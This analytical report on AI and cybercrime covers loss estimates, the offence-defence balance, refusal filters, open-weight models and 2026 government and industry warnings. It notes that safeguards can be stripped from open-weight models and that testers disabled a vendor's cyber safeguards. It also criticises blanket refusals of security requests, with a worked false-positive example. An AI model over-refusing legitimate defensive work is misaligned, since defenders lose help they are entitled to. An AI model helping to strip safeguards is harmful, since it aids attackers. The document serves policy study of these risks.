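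Company reports are good evidence that criminals use AI, particularly when several competitors describe similar behaviour, but poor evidence of how much crime results. A count of banned accounts does not show how many attacks those accounts made possible, or how many attackers used no AI.

### How much cybercrime is there?

To measure how much crime AI has added, researchers need to know how much there would be without it. Estimates of the current total vary widely. Victims reported more than $16 billion in losses to the FBI for 2024, according to *Tracking the unseen* (2026), by the United Nations' crime research institute, UNICRI. It also cites an industry alliance's estimate that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. The two figures cover different places and crimes, and neither separates out the losses due to AI.

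Surveys can also make fraud seem more common than it is. Computing's *Cyber fraud and geopolitics reshaping global threat landscape, warns WEF* describes a World Economic Forum survey in which nearly three-quarters of respondents said that online fraud had affected them or someone they knew in 2025. If each respondent thought of 50 acquaintances, about three-quarters would know a victim even with fewer than 3% of people affected.

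Lukosiute and colleagues at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, made the most careful recent attempt at a total. They reviewed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, made up of $200 billion in individuals' losses, $200 billion in businesses' losses and repair costs, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. Their 90% confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

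The business figure shows why the interval is so wide. It starts from an official UK survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% of which had experienced a breach or attack. About 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, at an average cost of £8,260 for the worst incident. Averaged over all businesses, that is about $726 each. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for other incidents, a step they describe as a subjective judgement, then scale it up to cover the public sector and the rest of the world. The cost data include fewer than 80 large businesses, so one very large employer could change the result considerably.

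The figure for individuals depends just as heavily on one assumption. A 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults covered six types of cybercrime, and Lukosiute and colleagues had to guess what share of all cybercrime against individuals those six types make up. They used 30% in their calculation, but the accompanying table lists 14% for 2024. Using 14% would raise the estimated losses from $200 billion to about $440 billion.

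FBI data narrow the range only slightly. The FBI received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Assuming losses elsewhere are proportional to the size of the economy, the worldwide total is about $630 billion if victims report 10% of crimes and about $70 billion if they report 90%. Most estimates of the real reporting rate are between 10% and 18%, but people who lose a lot may be more likely to report it, in which case $630 billion is too high.

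Even a large effect of AI could go unnoticed. If AI raised damages by 20%, the central estimate would rise from $500 billion to $600 billion, still well inside the original interval. The extra $100 billion would reach a level of harm that some AI companies have treated as catastrophic, but Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect such an increase directly.

They also count hacking and fraud together, which the International AI Safety Report does not. Criminals often steal personal data to sell to fraudsters, so a break-in classed as hacking may cause most of its losses through fraud. Assessing the two separately can leave out part of the damage from either.

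Ransomware should be easier to measure because victims often pay in cryptocurrency, which investigators can trace, but the indicators conflict here too. Proxyrack quotes an estimate by the tracing company Chainalysis that payments fell about 8% in 2025, to $820 million. The median payment rose by 368%, and the number of attacks reached a record, so any apparent effect of AI would depend on the measure used. Proxyrack also quotes an IBM finding that 16% of the breaches it studied in 2025 involved AI-assisted attacks. This figure comes closest to measuring AI's share, but it applies only to IBM's sample, and some of those attacks might have succeeded without AI.

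Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest looking for signs of AI in the crimes instead of in total losses. Researchers could check samples of malicious software for AI-generated code, follow what criminals say about AI tools on their forums, and track changes in fraud operations' workforces. If a scam centre kept its income while employing far fewer people to write to victims, that would be better evidence of AI's effect than a change in total worldwide losses.

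## On what did the report's experts disagree?

The experts recorded very little disagreement, and none of it mentions hacking or fraud. The largest dispute about crime in the International AI Safety Report is whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. No edition answers this question or names the people on either side, but several contributors have taken positions in their own publications.

### Who dissented, and about what

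The "Differing views" appendix of the interim report has two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, Ireland's member of the Expert Advisory Panel. In the first, he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He worried that readers would think the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would take less notice as a result. In the second, he asked future editions to assess what generative AI does to education, democracy and the spread of information. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

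The 2025 and 2026 editions have no such appendix, but this doesn't show that everyone agreed. Only panel members could add to the interim appendix, so it would not have included an objection from a writer or a senior adviser. In the 2025 report, the contributors say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they don't list the questions.

The interim report's summary lists AI-enabled hacking among several risks whose likelihood researchers debated, along with biological attacks, large-scale effects on jobs and loss of control over AI. It attributes their disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what society will do to limit the risks, and how well those measures will work. Two researchers could therefore agree about what AI could do in May 2024 but disagree about the risk of hacking because only one expected companies to fix their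 software in time. The summary discusses all these risks together, so it doesn't show how much of the debate was about hacking.

When the writers call something "unclear", the experts may all agree that the evidence is too weak for a conclusion. Every edition leaves open whether AI favours attackers or defenders, but the reason has changed. In May 2024 the writers had no substantial evidence that AI could automate attacks sophisticated enough to make a difference. By February 2026 AI could do many of the tasks involved, and the writers were unsure which side would make better use of it.

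### Why AI might favour attackers

Researchers call this question the offence-defence balance. According to the 2025 report, AI is likely to tip the balance towards attackers only under certain conditions. One is that AI automates tasks needed for an attack but not the matching defences. The other is that attackers get the most capable AI while some defenders do not.

Software repair comes close to meeting the first condition. AI can find flaws for either side, but an attacker can exploit a flaw immediately, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. The October 2025 update reports that even the AI systems built for defence in DARPA's contest repaired only about four in five of the planted flaws they found. Installing a patch can also take longer than writing it. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, left systems exposed for weeks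 after its patch came out because administrators were slow to apply it.

The second condition depends on money and rules. The 2025 report cites small firms that cannot afford AI defences, hospitals with many old and incompatible systems, and electricity substations where strict requirements slow the adoption of new technology. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls such defenders "trailing-edge organizations" and contrasts them with large technology companies, which willingly pay for the best protection. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) extends the argument to countries. A government can lose access to leading AI because of its price, a lack of infrastructure or another state's export controls, while its adversaries keep using it.

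Bengio and colleagues added in the 2026 report that operators of critical systems find it hard to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality. A hospital, for example, could not accept a defensive tool that shut down its patient records one day in ten. Attackers can use much less reliable tools. An exploit that fails nine times in ten is still worth trying on a thousand companies, since it would get into about a hundred of them.

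For these reasons, the 2025 report predicted a dangerous transition. AI can check new code before release, but most organisations depend on code written before such tools existed. Attackers can search that old code for flaws faster than its owners can repair it. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist and senior adviser to the interim and 2025 reports, and her colleagues similarly argued in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) that AI would probably benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term.

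### Why AI might favour defenders

Defenders can search for flaws first, because a software company has its own source code and can run AI tools on it before any attacker sees the product. For example, Google's Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the developers fixed it. The 2026 report also mentions proposals to have AI rewrite large amounts of old code to make it more secure, which could shorten the transition.

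Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton both contributed to the 2025 and 2026 reports. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour, because defenders can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers exploit them.

Defenders also have an advantage after a break-in. The October 2025 update presents two familiar, opposing arguments: an attacker needs only one serious flaw, while a defender has to fix them all, but an attacker usually has to take several actions, each of which the defender might detect. If an intruder needs ten actions to reach a company's backups, and the security team has a 10% chance of noticing each one, the team will detect the intruder about 65% of the time. If AI monitoring raises the chance to 20% per action, that rises to about 89%.

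Both arguments can be true because they concern different stages of the attack chain. Defenders struggle to keep attackers out because they have to fix every flaw, while attackers who get in struggle to finish without being detected. But detection only helps if somebody responds in time. An AI agent that completes all ten actions in an hour could be gone before anyone reads the alert, and a small company may have nobody watching at night.

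*Cybersecurity AI* offers some experimental evidence for the defenders' side. In contests where AI agents attacked and defended live systems, the researchers compared how often agents gained initial access with how often they defended successfully. When a defence counted only if the service kept running, the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The researchers call this near-parity and conclude that an advantage for attackers is not inevitable.

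That conclusion is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence about hospitals or small firms. The difference may have been non-significant only because the experiment was too small. More importantly, the agents competed under the same constraints, so the contest left out the unequal resources that much of the argument that attackers have the advantage depends on.

### Could both sides be right?

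Some of the disagreement is about timing. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe concluded that growing investment by both attackers and defenders can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel was in the writing group for the 2025 report.

As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws and defenders immediately repair every flaw they find. Attackers can use only the flaws they have found and defenders have missed.

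| Share of flaws attackers find | Usable flaws if defenders find the same share | Usable flaws if defenders find only 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |
| 99% | 1 | 89 |

If both sides improve together, attackers gain until each side finds half the flaws, and then lose almost everything. If the defenders don't improve, attackers keep gaining. A large technology company could be in the middle column and a small hospital in the last one, even if both use the same software, because the hospital may not install the fixes.

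Song's short-term warning is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in well-equipped defenders. The remaining dispute is over how long the transition will last and how many organisations will have good defences before it ends. The 2026 report suggests that the answers depend partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for using AI. These choices affect defenders' ability to keep up, which is taken as given in the table.

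### Should AI companies refuse requests about hacking?

A security consultant and a criminal might both ask an AI model to find a way into a server, and the model often cannot distinguish between them. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive safeguards, such as refusing every request related to hacking, can hamper defenders.

Even an accurate filter has this problem, because most people who ask about security are probably not criminals. Suppose an AI company receives 10,000 requests about security, 100 of them from criminals. If its filter blocks 90% of the criminals' requests and 5% of the others, it will block 90 criminal requests and 495 legitimate ones. Loosening the filter would block fewer legitimate requests but let more criminal ones through.

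Companies have tried narrower measures. They close accounts linked to known attackers, look for distinctive requests, such as requests to write malicious software, and limit some products to organisations they have vetted. Vetting lets trusted defenders use capabilities that would be dangerous if they were available to everyone. But it could create the unequal access that the 2025 report warned about, if large security companies pass the checks and small hospitals never apply.

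Governments face a similar choice about how much to restrict research on cyberattacks. Defenders learn to protect systems partly by studying how to attack them. The 2025 report points out that a country that restricts this research could weaken its own security, especially if other countries allow it. Neither full edition says how strict the limits should be.

### The dispute over open-weight models

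Restrictions on requests have little effect on an open-weight model, because attackers can remove its safeguards, retrain it for hacking and use it offline. They may also use it to find weaknesses in similar closed models. The developer cannot recall the model either. The 2025 report notes that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, fits on a USB stick.

The same features can help the defenders with the fewest resources. These defenders can adapt an open-weight model that they could not afford to develop, and a hospital can search its own systems for flaws without sending sensitive data to another company. Outside researchers can also examine the model more thoroughly. A ban on open weights could therefore take a tool away from the organisations described in the second condition, while well-funded attackers looked for other ways to get one.

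Contributors have published different views on the risks of open models. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models could be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Seger was later a writer on the 2025 and 2026 reports. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues found too little research to establish how much risk open models add beyond that of existing technology.

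That added risk is called marginal risk, and according to the 2025 report, a "high-level consensus" has emerged that it is the right measure. People who accept this method can still disagree about whether to release a particular model. The report also describes a weakness in the method. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, developers could justify every release and still end up with a model that nobody would have approved at the start.

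The 2026 report comes close to taking a side on the release of open-weight models. It states that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers of these models "should not release models without evaluating risks". This is effectively a recommendation, although it leaves developers free to release a model after evaluating it.

The 2026 report estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. That estimate comes from general benchmarks, so the gap in hacking may be larger or smaller. If it is the same, then by about the end of 2027 an open-weight model could match the OpenAI models that solved the UK's hardest cyber range. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and criminals could do much the same to an open-weight model.

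### What the events of 2026 add

On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The agencies predicted that AI would improve defence "over time" but said it was already increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. They expected the most advanced models to transform both attack and defence within months. The United States had declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report four months earlier, so its participation in the warning suggests that it did not object to strong official warnings about AI and hacking.

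The agencies' position is close to the 2025 report's prediction of a dangerous transition. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), a summary by Australia's signals intelligence agency, adds that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The October 2025 update had already found that defenders sometimes had only days to repair a flaw after its disclosure. The agencies' warning is still a forecast, and it came soon after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software flaws. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) links the attention to AI hacking to that announcement.

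In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and other tech companies made a similar appeal in an open letter, writing that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences (Welch, 2026, *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action*). CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* lists hospitals among the organisations that could soon be at risk.

Competitors who seldom campaign together signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, but so did security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which would gain customers if spending on defence surged. The letter is better evidence of what the industry believes than of whether attackers or defenders are winning. A "limited window" implies that defenders can still change the outcome, which fits the interim report's observation that forecasts depend on how people expect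 society to respond.

Even within that window, defenders cannot install every patch at once. The 2025 report points out that changes to systems in daily use require rigorous testing to avoid disrupting operations. While a hospital or an electricity company tests a patch, its systems stay exposed.
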